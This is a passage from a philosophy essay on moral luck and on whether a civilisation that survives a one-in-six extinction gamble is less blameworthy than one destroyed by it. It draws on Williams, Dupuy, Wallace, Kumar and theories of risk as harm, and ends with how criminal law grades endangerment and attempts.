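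Gerald Lang defends a similar view in *Strokes of Luck* (2021). According to *Gerald Lang*, Blomberg's (2022) review of the book, Lang starts from the idea that recklessness is wrong because it can hurt people. On his view, anyone who acts wrongly becomes "consequentially liable" to blame in proportion to how bad the results are. They cannot complain that this is unfair, because they could have avoided it by doing what they were obliged to do.

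Lang doesn't extend this to praise. If two snipers each try to save a man from hanging by shooting through the rope, and one misses through no fault of his own, they deserve equal praise. The same should be true of two civilisations that take a justified risk to deflect an asteroid, even if one of them dies in the attempt.

Otsuka and Lang have a good answer to the charge that outcome luck is unfair. But extra blame could be fair without being deserved. A gambler who loses her savings can't complain about having to bear the loss, but the loss doesn't make her decision any more foolish. Lang tries to show that the extra blame is deserved by arguing that bad results make the wrongdoer's state of mind worse, a claim Talbert rejects.

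Blomberg suggests that Lang doesn't need this claim. People who believe in outcome luck can say that when we blame someone, we judge how their will relates to something bad that happened. *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm* similarly makes deserved blame depend on two independent variables, one of which is wrongfulness. On such a view, the two civilisations' leaders had equally bad motives, but only one group's motives led to eight billion deaths. This seems the clearest way to say what blame involves besides disregard.

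### Hartman's three assassins

Arguing that luck in results is no more unfair than luck in circumstances removes an objection to outcome luck, but as Hartman recognises, it doesn't show that outcome luck exists. Moore tries to show that it does by claiming that "luck is luck", so if it matters morally anywhere, it matters everywhere. Hartman thinks this just restates what Moore needs to prove, so he argues from analogy instead.

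Three assassins have the same plan. Sneezy would have fired, but a sneezing fit stops her. Off-Target fires, but a bird flies into the bullet's path. Bullseye fires and kills her target. Hartman assumes that Off-Target is more blameworthy than Sneezy, because only Off-Target carried out her intention. Both in that pair and between Off-Target and Bullseye, only luck separates the assassins, their states of mind are nearly the same, and what happens depends on a voluntary act. Hartman concludes that we have good evidence, though not proof, that Bullseye is more blameworthy than Off-Target.

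An opponent could reply that Off-Target and Bullseye did the same thing, while Sneezy did not. Hartman answers that this difference matters only if people who freely do the same thing always deserve the same blame, which is what the two sides disagree about. A better reply, from the encyclopedia entry, is to deny that Off-Target is more blameworthy than Sneezy. We are more confident that circumstances affect blame when someone never forms a bad intention, as with a would-be Nazi who moved to Argentina, but that case is much less like the difference between a hit and a miss.

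Hartman's first comparison, applied to civilisations, is between one whose equipment fails before anyone is in danger and one that gambles and survives. It seems plausible that the second is more to blame, but an obvious reason is that it put eight billion people at risk. A civilisation that gambled and was destroyed did the same, so this reason doesn't support blaming it more than the survivor. The analogy therefore seems weaker for the civilisations than for the assassins.

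Hartman also tries to explain why the twins seem equally guilty to so many people. He borrows John Greco's distinction between how good or bad someone is as a person and what they are praiseworthy or blameworthy for. A driver who kills someone is no worse a person than an equally reckless driver who hits nobody, and Hartman thinks we wrongly infer from this that she is no more blameworthy. Similarly, he could say that the survivors' leaders are no better as people than the dead leaders but are to blame for fewer deaths. Zimmerman could accept nearly all of this, but he would say that the extra deaths affect only the scope of blame.

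### How much blame can eight billion deaths add?

If results do add to blame, we need to know how much. Nagel remarks that overall culpability seems to be "the product" of a person's fault and the seriousness of the outcome. This can't be literally true, because the survivors would then deserve no blame, since nobody died and any fault multiplied by zero is zero. Even Nagel's lucky drunk driver has something to reproach himself for, so taking the risk must itself deserve some blame.

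Gambling with eight billion lives is surely worse than taking the same chance with one, so it would be strange to count every death that happens but ignore how many people were at risk. We would be doing this if we assigned a fixed amount of blame for taking the risk and added more for each death, without limit. After eight billion deaths, the fixed amount would be negligible, and a generation that risked extinction and survived would be almost innocent compared with one that took the same risk and died out.

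Suppose instead that a civilisation deserves one point of blame for each expected death and *k* further points for each actual death. If *N* people face a chance *p* of dying together, a civilisation that survives deserves *pN* points and one that is destroyed deserves *pN + kN*. The destroyed civilisation therefore deserves 1 + *k/p* times as much blame, or seven times as much when *k* is 1 and the risk is one in six.

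Population size cancels out of the ratio, so total blame can grow without limit while the survivors still deserve a seventh as much as the dead. Counting the people who would have been born later would raise both totals without changing the ratio. With the same *k*, a drunk driver who had a 2 per cent chance of killing someone, and did, would deserve 51 times as much blame as one who got home. The outcome makes a smaller proportional difference for the civilisations because their risk was much higher.

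The table gives the blame, in billions of points, for five civilisations of eight billion people. All of them gambled for trivial reasons.

| Risk and result | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One in six, survived | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| One in six, destroyed | 9.33 | 2.13 |
| 40 per cent, survived | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 99 per cent, survived | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| One in a million, destroyed | 8.00 | 0.80 |

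When *k* is 1, a civilisation that took a one-in-a-million risk and died deserves more blame than one that took a 99 per cent risk and survived, which is very hard to believe. The ranking is more plausible when *k* is 0.1. A civilisation that survived a 40 per cent risk then deserves more blame than one that died after taking a one-in-six risk, and this order reverses only when *k* rises above about 0.23. So someone who believes in outcome luck can still think that a more reckless survivor deserves more blame than a civilisation that died, as long as the deaths don't add too much blame.

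The numbers are only illustrative, since Wolf is probably right that we can't measure blame so precisely, but they show that "more deaths, more blame" covers very different views. Nahmias (2017), answering a question on the website AskPhilosophers, makes a similar distinction about wrongness. He argues that several murders are more wrong than one, and notes that a stronger version of this claim would make *n* murders *n* times worse. We could accept the weaker claim about blame and still think that each further death adds less than the one before, and that the total never passes some limit.

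Moore's argument gives little support to the view that blame grows without limit as the number of deaths rises. Nobody can feel eight billion times as guilty as someone who has killed one person. If our feelings are good evidence of how much blame people deserve, this suggests that blame levels off. But our feelings may be too crude to reflect such large numbers, in which case they are poor evidence about catastrophes.

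Perhaps, then, there is a maximum amount of blame anyone can deserve. This would limit only the leaders' blame, not how bad the deaths are, so the last billion victims would still matter. If risking everyone's life is enough to reach the maximum, the twins deserve equal blame even if results normally affect blame, because the survivors already deserve the maximum.

But a civilisation that deliberately exterminated itself against most people's wishes would then deserve no more blame than the survivors, and most of us would think it deserves much more. If we set the ceiling high enough to allow for this, actual deaths can also add to the destroyed civilisation's blame. So a ceiling makes the twins equally blameworthy only if we also give up the difference in blame between recklessness and mass murder.

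If results affect blame, the dead probably deserve somewhat more blame than the survivors, but not so much more that the survivors' guilt becomes trivial. The difference might also change over time. Fazeli (2026), in *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*, argues that people become less blameworthy as they receive the moral harm they deserve, and that this can happen even after they die. If that harm has to come from other people's condemnation, the destroyed civilisation will always deserve as much blame as it did at the end, because nobody is left to condemn it. The survivors could come to deserve less, but only if people who benefited from the gamble were willing to condemn those who took it.

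## Only the outcome can justify: the retrospective view

Both sides of the argument about guilt assume that the gamble was already unjustified when the leaders chose it. Bernard Williams, however, argued in his 1976 essay *Moral Luck* that for some choices, nothing anyone knows at the time can show whether they are justified. If an extinction gamble is one of these choices, a civilisation that survived might turn out to have been justified and an identical one that died out might not, even though both made the same choice in the same way.

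### The painter and his family

Williams imagines a painter, whom he calls Gauguin, who leaves his family to live in Tahiti, where he hopes to become a great artist. Gauguin cares about his wife and children and knows that his leaving may be grim for them. He cannot know whether he has the talent. Williams claims that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself". Gauguin will have a basis for thinking that he was justified if he succeeds, but not if he fails.

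It is hard to see how a moral rule could have told Gauguin in advance that he was allowed to leave his family. A rule that lets great artists leave is no help, because he doesn't yet know whether he is one. A rule for people who are convinced that they are great artists would reward stubbornness and self-delusion. Requiring the conviction to be reasonable is no better, since it is unclear what would make it reasonable, and Williams questions whether Gauguin is supposed to consult professors of art.

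Only some kinds of failure would show that Gauguin was wrong to go to Tahiti. If an injury on the way stops him from ever painting again, he has hurt his family for nothing, but he never finds out whether he could have been a great painter. Williams calls this an extrinsic failure and says it leaves the choice neither justified nor unjustified. The choice is shown to be unjustified only if Gauguin paints and turns out not to be good enough, which Williams calls an intrinsic failure.

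Gauguin's intrinsic luck depends mostly on what he himself is like, but Williams thinks intrinsic luck more often depends partly on other things. Tolstoy's Anna Karenina leaves her husband and son for Vronsky, and the relationship fails because too much depends on it. That is an intrinsic failure, though its causes lie partly in Vronsky. If he had died in an accident, her hopes would have ended without being proved wrong.

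Williams explains why success matters so much by looking at how people judge their past decisions. With most decisions, we care whether we thought well, because we will face similar ones again. Someone who loses a sensible bet can regret losing the money and still have nothing to learn. Gauguin's choice is different because it shapes the person who later judges it. If he succeeds, his life gets much of its meaning from his painting, so he can't wish, all things considered, that he had stayed at home. If he fails, he has nothing to weigh against what he did to his family, and he will most deeply regret the decision itself. In this sense, success can justify the decision "for him".

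A very risky, high-stakes choice qualifies only if its result also changes what the people who made it find important in their lives. A civilisation that risked extinction for enough wealth to transform how everybody lived might qualify, but one that did so for a single slightly better year would not.

### Does success really justify anything?

Most people would say that whether Gauguin was justified depends on what he had reason to believe when he left. If he had never painted anything and only felt that he had greatness in him, his later success would not make leaving any less foolish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection and suggests that Williams confuses being justified in making a decision with defending it afterwards, which people often do by pointing to good results.

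Williams's answer depends on Gauguin's changed outlook, and it isn't obvious that a change of outlook can justify anything. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, finds problems with six readings of what the justification might be. On the most refined reading, success gives Gauguin a new perspective that frees him from regretting his decision overall. But Lang also describes a painter who achieves very little and gradually decides that the attempt was what mattered. He too stops regretting his decision, though only because he has changed his standard for success. Survivors whose gamble brought none of the wealth they wanted could easily do the same, and come to admire themselves for having been bold.

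In a postscript written years later, Williams tried to clear up a misunderstanding about his target. He suggested reserving "morality" for a particular system of ideas that especially emphasizes obligation and resistance to luck, and using "ethics" for any scheme that relies on informal sanctions and absorbed attitudes to regulate how people treat each other. He was attacking morality in the narrow sense, not denying that people have ethical claims on one another. Gauguin's family can therefore still complain, whether or not we call their complaint moral. Lang quotes Williams asking what comfort it would be to a man whom everyone hates to learn that their hatred is "not moral".

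Lang points out that this makes it harder to say what Gauguin's justification is worth. If the content of his family's complaint is what matters, and his success doesn't answer it, the justification seems to give him little except peace of mind.

### When does a civilisation succeed?

On Williams's view, a civilisation can survive its gamble and still have been unjustified in taking it. If nobody dies but the technology turns out to be useless, the project has failed intrinsically, so the gamble was unjustified. If the technology works perfectly but an unrelated asteroid kills everyone the next morning, before anybody has benefited, the failure is extrinsic, so the gamble was neither justified nor unjustified.

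The twins are a simpler case, because the survivor got what it gambled for and the other civilisation died from a danger within the project itself. Williams's view distinguishes between them more sharply than Moore's does, since Moore thinks both acted wrongly and one deserves more blame.

But the twins know that their chance of extinction is one in six, whereas nobody could have told Gauguin his chance of becoming a great painter. Before the gamble, the leaders can list everything that counts for and against it, including how likely each result is. They don't know which result they will get, but neither does anyone who makes a bet. The example therefore lacks the feature of Gauguin's case that seemed to make it necessary to wait for the outcome. Real generations rarely know their odds, so they may be more like him.

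### Dupuy's urn

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy applied Williams's idea to the whole of humanity in a paper he gave at Stanford in 2005. He starts with an urn in which two thirds of the balls are black and one third are white. You have to bet on the colour of a ball before you see it, and you put it back after each draw. You should bet on black every time, even though you will be wrong about a third of the time. If a white ball comes out, you were still right to bet on black, because no later information can change how rational the bet was.

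Dupuy thinks moral judgement is different because it can depend on the outcome. In his version of the drunk-driver case, a man skids over a pedestrian crossing, and both the law and morality judge him differently if a child was on it. Dupuy says the result also affects how we judge a sober driver who has nothing to reproach himself for. His next example is Gauguin. He then argues that humanity, "taken as a collective subject", has made a choice of the same kind in developing its powers. That choice may lead to irreversible catastrophes, or we may find a way to avert or get past them. Nobody can tell which, so "the judgment can only be retrospective".

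The comparison with the urn is less helpful than it looks, because Dupuy asks a different question about each case. He asks whether the bet was rational, but whether the driver was morally at fault. If we ask the same question about both, the contrast disappears. Driving home drunk was just as irrational whether or not a child was on the crossing, as Enoch says of decisions in general. Someone who rejects outcome luck will add that it was just as blameworthy. Williams's own notion of agent-regret explains why the sober driver feels terrible without implying that he was any less justified in driving.

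It is also odd to describe humanity as having made a choice. In *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, a review of Dupuy's book on catastrophe, Childs describes Dupuy's earlier work on how societies can seem to their own members to have a momentum that nobody controls. If technology develops like that, humanity is much less like Gauguin, who knew what he was doing and could have stayed. The comparison fits the twins' gamble better, because their leaders took it in a single decision.

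### Why Dupuy distrusts probability

Dupuy thinks humanity's situation differs from the urn because our uncertainty about catastrophe comes from the kind of systems we live in, and more research would not remove it. An economist might reply that our situation is just a harder version of the urn, in which we don't know the proportions of black and white but can still assign our own probabilities and bet accordingly. Leonard Savage made this approach standard in the 1950s, but Dupuy thinks it hides the difference between the two cases.

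Ecosystems, for example, can absorb much damage and then change abruptly once they cross a threshold, and the warning signs come too late. While the threshold is far away, the damage seems harmless, so cost-benefit analysis is useless. Technical systems can amplify small early accidents until they set the direction of the whole system. And nobody can predict events that depend on knowledge we don't yet have, because anyone who could predict the knowledge would already have it. Dupuy adds that we may not even be aware of our ignorance. Each possible catastrophe is also a single event, unlike a draw from an urn, which we can repeat.

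These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure such as one in six, but they don't show that we have to wait for the result before judging the choice. If someone blows up a building with no idea whether people are inside, we can condemn them without knowing the probability or searching the rubble. Dupuy says that once we come near a critical threshold, we must not cross it under any circumstances. He makes that judgement in advance, so a civilisation that crossed the threshold and survived would still have broken his rule.

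### Looking back from a future catastrophe

Dupuy does not want to wait for the outcome. He thinks the main obstacle to preventing catastrophe is that we often know a disaster is coming but can't believe it. The philosopher Henri Bergson recalled that before August 1914, war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. If we do prevent a disaster, it still seems impossible, and the effort looks wasted. Dupuy's remedy is to imagine ourselves living after the catastrophe and looking back at the present.

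Dupuy, in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, illustrates this with the philosopher Günther Anders's retelling of the story of Noah. Tired of having his warnings ignored, Noah puts on sackcloth and ashes, as if someone in his family had died. When people ask him who is dead, he tells them they are. When they ask when it happened, he answers, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark so that his prediction "may become false".

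The carpenter's remark contains a paradox that Dupuy takes seriously. To frighten us enough, the catastrophe must seem fixed in the future. But if fear leads us to prevent it, there is no such future to look back from. His solution is to suppose that prevention works with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small chance of an accident. As long as ε is not zero, the catastrophe stays in the future as that accident, and that prospect makes us act.

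The exercise can be useful even to someone who doubts this metaphysics, but it is hard to combine with the claim that only the outcome can justify the choice. Before the gamble, the twins' leaders can anticipate a five-in-six chance of a favourable verdict and a one-in-six chance of a terrible one. If they weigh these against each other, they are doing the calculation Dupuy wanted to avoid. If they decide that the terrible verdict is too bad to risk, the gamble is unjustified before anything happens, and later success cannot change that.

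Dupuy says we can anticipate that the judgement will depend on what we later learn, but he does not say we can anticipate the judgement itself. His position is consistent, but it would give the leaders very little guidance.

### A verdict nobody is left to give

Dupuy wants to make sure that our descendants never have to say "too late". The disaster he has in mind there leaves people alive in conditions where no decent human life is possible, whereas extinction leaves nobody to say it. Anders's Noah makes this point when he warns that after the flood it will be too late even to remember, and says he has come to mourn the dead while someone still can.

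If success justifies the gamble and only survivors can judge it, then every verdict on a gamble that ends in either success or extinction will be favourable. Suppose 600 civilisations each take a one-in-six risk of extinction, and those that survive get what they wanted. On average, 500 survive and report that they were justified. If the risk is instead 99 per cent, about six survive, and they also report that they were justified, although their gamble was almost certain to end in extinction. The survivors' agreement is therefore no evidence of whether they should have taken the risk, even if they all know exactly how large it was.

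Williams's account has a further difficulty, because it relies on how the people who chose will later see their choice. If the destroyed civilisation takes a year to die, its leaders can only look back on their choice with regret. If everyone dies in a second, nobody sees the choice as a failure, and it is unclear what would make it unjustified. But surely the leaders can't make their choice easier to justify by picking a technology that would kill people faster.

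A defender could say that the gamble is unjustified if it ends in extinction, even if nobody is left to say so. This is sensible, since people can deserve blame when nobody survives to blame them. But then something other than the choosers' later perspective has to explain why success would have justified the gamble. The obvious candidate is the value of what the gamble achieved. Lang considers this reading of the Gauguin case and rejects it as an account of Williams, partly because the value of the paintings would not explain why it matters how Gauguin fails. The same reading also seems wrong for the twins, since the wealth would have to justify exposing eight billion people to the risk.

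### Justified to whom?

Even if success justifies the gamble for the leaders, it may not justify the gamble to the people they endangered. Gauguin's family lost something whether or not he became a great painter, but most of the surviving civilisation's citizens ended up richer and unharmed, so they may seem to have nothing to complain about.

An example from Williams suggests otherwise, though he uses it for a different purpose. A trustee for young children is not entitled to gamble with their money, even if all the winnings will go to them. Success does not "remove, or start to remove, that objection". The trustee would be free to take the same risk with his own money. The leaders of the surviving civilisation are much more like the trustee than like Gauguin, and they gambled with people's lives. Calling humanity a collective subject makes this easy to miss, because it sounds as though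 a single person had risked only what was theirs.

Williams also thinks that a politician's justified choice can still wrong some people, and that those people may properly reject the justification even if everyone else accepts it. A citizen who never agreed to the gamble could therefore enjoy her new wealth and still deny that anyone was entitled to risk her life for it.

In *The View from Here* (2013), R. Jay Wallace examines Williams's argument and denies that later events can justify an earlier choice. In one of his cases, which Nagel describes in the London Review of Books, a friend breaks his promise to drive you to the airport. You miss your flight, and the plane crashes with no survivors. Your friend was still wrong to break his promise, even though you can't regret that he did.

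### Descendants who owe their lives to the gamble

People born after a successful gamble have an even stronger reason to be glad of it. Who exists depends on who has children together and when they conceive. A huge increase in wealth would change where people lived, whom they married and when they had children, so after a few generations perhaps nobody alive would have existed if the civilisation had refused the gamble. If their lives are worth living, the gamble has not made any of them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. This is an example of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem, the difficulty of explaining how a choice can be objectionable on behalf of people who owe their existence to it.

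Wallace takes up Parfit's example of a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. She can't look after the child properly. If she had waited, she could have given a child a better start, but it would have been a different child. She loves the child she has, the child is glad to be alive, and neither of them can wish that she had waited.

In *Précis of The View from Here*, Wallace (2016) argues that the girl's inability to regret her decision does not justify it. To affirm something, in his sense, is to prefer on balance that it had not been otherwise. When we love a person, we affirm their existence, and this commits us to affirming whatever was necessary for it. This "affirmation dynamic" can commit us to affirming wrong decisions, and even disasters without which the people we love would not have been born. He regards the result as a modest form of nihilism, because it commits us to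 affirming things that don't deserve it.

If Wallace is right, a descendant of the survivors can't wish that the civilisation had refused to gamble, but she can still say that it should have refused. Her gladness would in any case be poor evidence that the gamble was justified, because if the civilisation had refused, different people would have been born, and they would have been just as glad that it refused.

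People whom the gamble endangered are in a different position. Wallace thinks that Gauguin should be deeply ambivalent even if he succeeds, because the family he wronged still have a claim against him. The girl's case is different, since the main complaint against her decision is her child's, and the child prefers being alive to never having existed. At first, eight billion people in the surviving civilisation have a complaint like that of Gauguin's family. Some of them will have children who would not otherwise have existed, and will then be unable to regret the gamble even though they were its victims. A century later, nearly all of the eight billion are dead and almost everyone alive is in the position of the girl's child, but the decision is no better justified than before.

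A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether Wallace can explain this ambivalence. If the wrong to Gauguin's family still counts in full, it seems to call for wholehearted regret, which affirming the decision is supposed to rule out. The same problem would arise for a survivor who resents the gamble but loves the child she had because of it. Her feelings may simply conflict, which is common, but then affirming her child does not rule out regret as completely as Wallace suggests.

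Nagel has a more basic doubt about whether someone who would not have been conceived if Hitler had not come to power is committed to affirming the Holocaust. He proposes a "statute of limitations" that lets us take much of the past as given and be glad of our lives without endorsing everything that led to them. Wallace (2016), in *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here*, admits that he has no argument that this attitude is incoherent, but he doesn't think it is how people usually feel about those they love. He also allows that the young mother can wish she could have had the same child later. Similarly, descendants of the survivors can wish that they had come to exist without anybody risking extinction.

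This disagreement makes little difference to whether the gamble was justified. If Nagel is right, the descendants don't have to affirm the gamble, and if Wallace is right, they have to affirm it but can't use this to justify it. The descendants also don't add the kind of luck that interested Williams, because their gladness was foreseeable. Wallace points out, in an earlier paper that Lang cites, that the 14-year-old could have foreseen that she would be unable to regret her decision. The leaders could likewise have predicted, before they gambled, that any descendants would be glad to exist, and this would have been just as true if the risk had been 99 per cent.

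## The gamble as a wrong in itself, in ethics and in law

A citizen who survives the gamble cannot point to anything she lost. She can only complain that the leaders had no right to stake her life, and that her survival does not change this. If she is right, the leaders wronged eight billion people, which is more than deciding badly or caring too little.

*'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen 2022) describes a small-scale version of the gamble. While Target is asleep, her housemate, Shooter, points a gun at her and plays a round of Russian roulette. The gun doesn't fire, and Shooter never plays again. If Target hears about it the next morning, she may become frightened, buy a lock or move out. She would escape these further effects if she never found out. That would leave what philosophers call a pure risk, in which the harm doesn't happen and the victim never knows that it might have.

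Shooter, using a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers, does to Target what the leaders did to each of their citizens. The parallel is closer if the leaders kept the gamble secret.

Bowen takes for granted that what Shooter does matters morally, but philosophers disagree about why. Some think that a risk of harm is itself a harm, so Target ends up worse off. Others think that Shooter wrongs her without harming her. A third group thinks that risking her life is wrong only because killing her would be. On all three views the surviving civilisation acted wrongly, but they differ on how it compares with one that took the same risk and went extinct.

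### Is a risk itself a harm?

Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that risk is itself a harm. According to Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Finkelstein holds that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and that anyone who imposes such a risk damages that interest. On this view, we prefer not to face a chance of harm, and thwarting that preference is bad for us.

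It would be convenient if she were right. Many people think the state may restrict what we do only to prevent harm to others, and if risk is a harm, this principle allows the state to stop Shooter. That harm would also explain why Target's right against him is so important. My right not to be tortured is stronger than my right not to be slapped, and a natural explanation is that torture would be much worse for me.

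But Target wakes up as well off as if Shooter had stayed in his own room. On the usual account of harm, which Bowen adopts, an event harms someone only if she would have been better off without it. The surviving citizens are an even harder case for Finkelstein, because they would have been poorer without the gamble. If the risk did them a small harm, the money presumably outweighed it, and we would have to say the leaders left them better off overall.

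Finkelstein can reply that Target did lose something, since she wanted not to be at risk. Bowen answers with the case of Dan, who wants it to snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. It snows, but he doesn't go, so the snow does him no good. Similarly, we usually want to avoid risks only because we want to avoid injury, so a risk that injures nobody frustrates nothing we want for its own sake. A few people may want safety for its own sake. Pure risks would then harm only them, but playing roulette with a sleeper seems equally objectionable whatever her reasons for wanting to be safe.

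Rowe asks when the harm of being put at risk is supposed to happen. Beth has a lottery machine containing twenty balls. If number 13 comes out, the machine fires a gun at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench and knows nothing about it. There is no risk before Beth switches the machine on, and none after a ball comes out, because the outcome is then settled. Any harm from the risk must therefore happen while the balls are tumbling. But if someone looking after Adam's interests had a perfect prediction that number 13 wouldn't come out, she would pay nothing to stop the machine, which is strange if the tumbling balls are already harming him.

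In another of Rowe's cases, Beth aims a revolver at Adam and pulls the trigger, reasonably believing that one of its six chambers holds a bullet. In fact it holds a blank, so Adam is never in danger. The risk exists only in Beth's mind, so it cannot set back any of his interests, yet she clearly wrongs him. Likewise, if the survivors' machine had a hidden fault that made it incapable of killing anyone, the leaders would still have chosen to take what they believed, on good evidence, was a one-in-six risk of killing everyone. Their citizens' complaint against them would be just as strong as if the danger had been real.

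### Traps that nobody steps in

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that a person needs a range of worthwhile options to live autonomously, and that imposing a risk on people takes options away from them. He compares this to setting a trap on a path. Even if nobody steps in the trap, stepping there is no longer an acceptable option. Oberdiek describes the lost options as a non-material harm, but denies that pure risk does any material harm, such as injury or fear. His view therefore falls somewhere between the claim that risk is itself a harm and the claim that it wrongs people without harming them.

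Bowen objects that Target is asleep and isn't choosing anything, so it is hard to say which option she lost. Babies cannot yet make autonomous choices, but playing Russian roulette with a baby is no better than playing it with an adult. An early review of Oberdiek's argument in the legal journal Jotwell adds that once the hammer has fallen on an empty chamber, the victim's options are the same as before.

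Kenneth Simons, who reviewed the book for Jotwell in 2018, describes a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. The patient is in great danger, but none of his options has become more dangerous than the others. An extinction gamble is similar, because if the machine kills everybody, it kills them wherever they are and whatever they choose to do.

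Oberdiek could say that the gamble restricted the citizens' options as completely as possible, because they had no safe option while it lasted. But this only restates the fact that they might all have died. Simons makes a similar point with two threats to a man sitting in a chair. A gun will kill him only if he stays still, and a contraption will kill him only if he moves. The contraption removes far more of his options, but if he plans to keep sitting, the gun is the more serious threat because it is much more likely to kill him. Loss of choice seems to matter here mainly when it makes death more likely.

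### Wronging people without harming them

It is simpler to accept that nobody is worse off but deny that this settles whether anyone was wronged. A stranger who lets himself into your house while you are away, takes a nap and leaves no trace has done you no harm, but you could reasonably object. The trustee who gambles with children's money and wins has not harmed them either, but they could also reasonably object.

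Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, illustrates risk with a driver who speeds down the street while you are teaching your child to ride a bike, and is gone before either of you can react. Neither of you is hurt, but Kumar thinks the driver wronged you both. He bases his explanation on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that we wrong people when we treat them in ways forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

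To test a principle that would let people speed, we compare drivers' reasons for wanting it with pedestrians' reasons for rejecting it. We have to compare them ex ante, before anyone knows who will be hit, so the objection to being hit counts in proportion to its likelihood. If the pedestrians' objection is stronger, they are entitled to have drivers slow down. A driver who speeds then wrongs them by failing to give them what he owes, whether or not he hits anyone, though hitting someone may affect what he must do to make amends.

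This is a good answer to the objection that nobody is worse off, but it makes the wrong of an extinction gamble oddly individual. Kumar rules out direct appeals to the total value of an outcome, so each citizen can object only on behalf of someone in her position, who faces a one-in-six chance of death in return for a share of the wealth. Suppose the leaders had instead exposed each citizen to a separate one-in-six chance of death. About 1.3 billion people would almost certainly have died, but the civilisation would have survived. Each person's odds would have been the same as in the extinction gamble, so if people cared only about their own deaths and their own wealth, they would have equally strong grounds for rejecting either policy. A contractualist can reply that people also have reason to want their children and their work to outlast them, so each has a stronger objection to the gamble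 that could kill everyone. That seems right, though it makes the wrong of risking extinction depend on how much people care about what happens after they die.

Other philosophers, including Tom Parr and Adam Slavny, think that an explanation of what is wrong with risk should start with the harm risked. On this view, it is wrong to play roulette with Target because the reasons against killing her are also reasons against taking a chance of killing her. Most of us would make a similar point to Shooter by telling him that he could have killed her. The view also explains why risking someone's death is worse than risking a bruise.

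Shooter wronged Target when he pulled the trigger, even though he didn't kill her. A critic may ask how the wrongness of a killing that never took place can make anything wrong. The explanation rests on Target's claim against being killed, which she had before Shooter entered the room and which he ignored when he pulled the trigger.

I think these explanations can be combined.

'What she was owed' and 'what might have happened to her' answer slightly different questions, though the danger of death gives Target her objection under Scanlon's test too. The two accounts differ over the twin civilisations. Kumar treats a case in which someone dies as risky conduct that turned out badly, so both civilisations wronged their citizens in the same way. If killing is the basic wrong and risking it is wrong only derivatively, the destroyed civilisation may have done something worse than the survivor,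 so Moore's position remains open. Zimmerman could still reply that the destroyed civilisation has more to answer for without being more to blame. The view that the gamble wrongs people however it ends therefore implies that the survivors wronged people, but it leaves open whether the destroyed civilisation is equally or more to blame.

### Can a gamble wrong people who are not yet born?

Kumar is mainly concerned with people who will live long after a risky choice. He starts with Parfit's case of a community that buries nuclear waste so that people can live slightly better for the next century. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about the age of 40. Their lives are worth living, and they would never have existed under a safer policy. Kumar thinks the policy wrongs them, and that it would have wronged the people living centuries later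 even if there had been no earthquake.

Kumar argues that a policy can endanger people who would not exist without it, although the non-identity problem seems to rule this out. He says that risk depends on what the choosers could know, and that it applies to people under a general description. He imagines a couple who are told to take a drug for six months before conceiving, because otherwise their child may have severe birth defects. They ignore the advice, and the child is healthy. Even if it later turns out that this child never carried the dangerous mutation, they put their child at risk and were lucky. In the same way, the community endangers whoever will live near the waste, although nobody can yet say who that will be.

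Parfit suggested that someone with a short but good life might waive any complaint about the choice that led to it. Kumar accepts that such people can't regret the choice, as Wallace says of the 14-year-old's child. But Kumar thinks they can still blame the people who made it for showing too little concern for whoever would come later.

The buried waste threatens future people with early death, whereas extinction would prevent them from ever existing. Kumar does not count an interest in existing among the interests relevant to Scanlon's test. He adds in a footnote that if the relevant future people never exist, the choice was wrong but wronged none of them. So on his view the destroyed civilisation did not wrong the generations it prevented. The survivor's descendants have no complaint about the risk of extinction either, since for them the alternative was never to have lived.

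The survivors' descendants would have a complaint if the gamble had also risked leaving them a ruined world. But then the surviving civilisation would have wronged more people than the destroyed one, simply because it had descendants. This is a good reason not to measure guilt by the number of people wronged. It also means that anyone who thinks the loss of future generations is the worst thing about extinction must also object to the gamble on some other ground. The gamble wronged somebody even if we count only the eight billion people alive at the time.

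### What the law does when nobody dies

Different branches of law treat dangerous conduct that causes no harm differently. Tort law, which lets people sue for compensation, mostly ignores it. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, report that courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort, quoting Finkelstein among others. Rowe points out that many more acts would call for compensation if risk were itself a harm. Under current tort law, the surviving citizens would probably have nothing to sue for.

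Criminal law punishes people for creating risks, but usually much less than for causing deaths. The table shows how the Model Penal Code grades conduct that endangers life, with the ordinary maximum sentence for each offence.

| State of mind | Nobody dies | Somebody dies |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | Reckless endangerment, one year | Manslaughter, ten years |
| Reckless, with extreme indifference to human life | Reckless endangerment, one year | Murder, life |
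| Intending to kill | Attempted murder, ten years | Murder, life |

Risking everybody's life to get richer surely shows extreme indifference to human life. If a court could try both sets of leaders, it would convict the dead civilisation's leaders of murder and the survivors' leaders of a misdemeanour. Some American states narrow the gap. In New York, reckless endangerment that shows depraved indifference to life is a felony punishable by up to seven years in prison, but the same conduct is still murder if someone dies.

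Legal systems disagree much more about attempts. The Model Penal Code generally grades an attempt as seriously as the completed crime, on the ground that someone who fails may be just as dangerous as someone who succeeds. It makes an exception for the gravest crimes, which is why attempted murder ranks below murder in the table. In French law, attempting a serious crime carries the same penalty as completing it. German judges may punish an attempt more leniently but don't have to, and California generally halves the sentence.

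The argument goes back at least to Plato's *Laws*, which says that a man who tries to kill someone but only wounds him deserves to be tried for murder, but that the court should banish him rather than execute him, out of respect for the luck that saved them both. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asked why an accident should reduce the punishment of a criminal who may be "equally dangerous and equally wicked".

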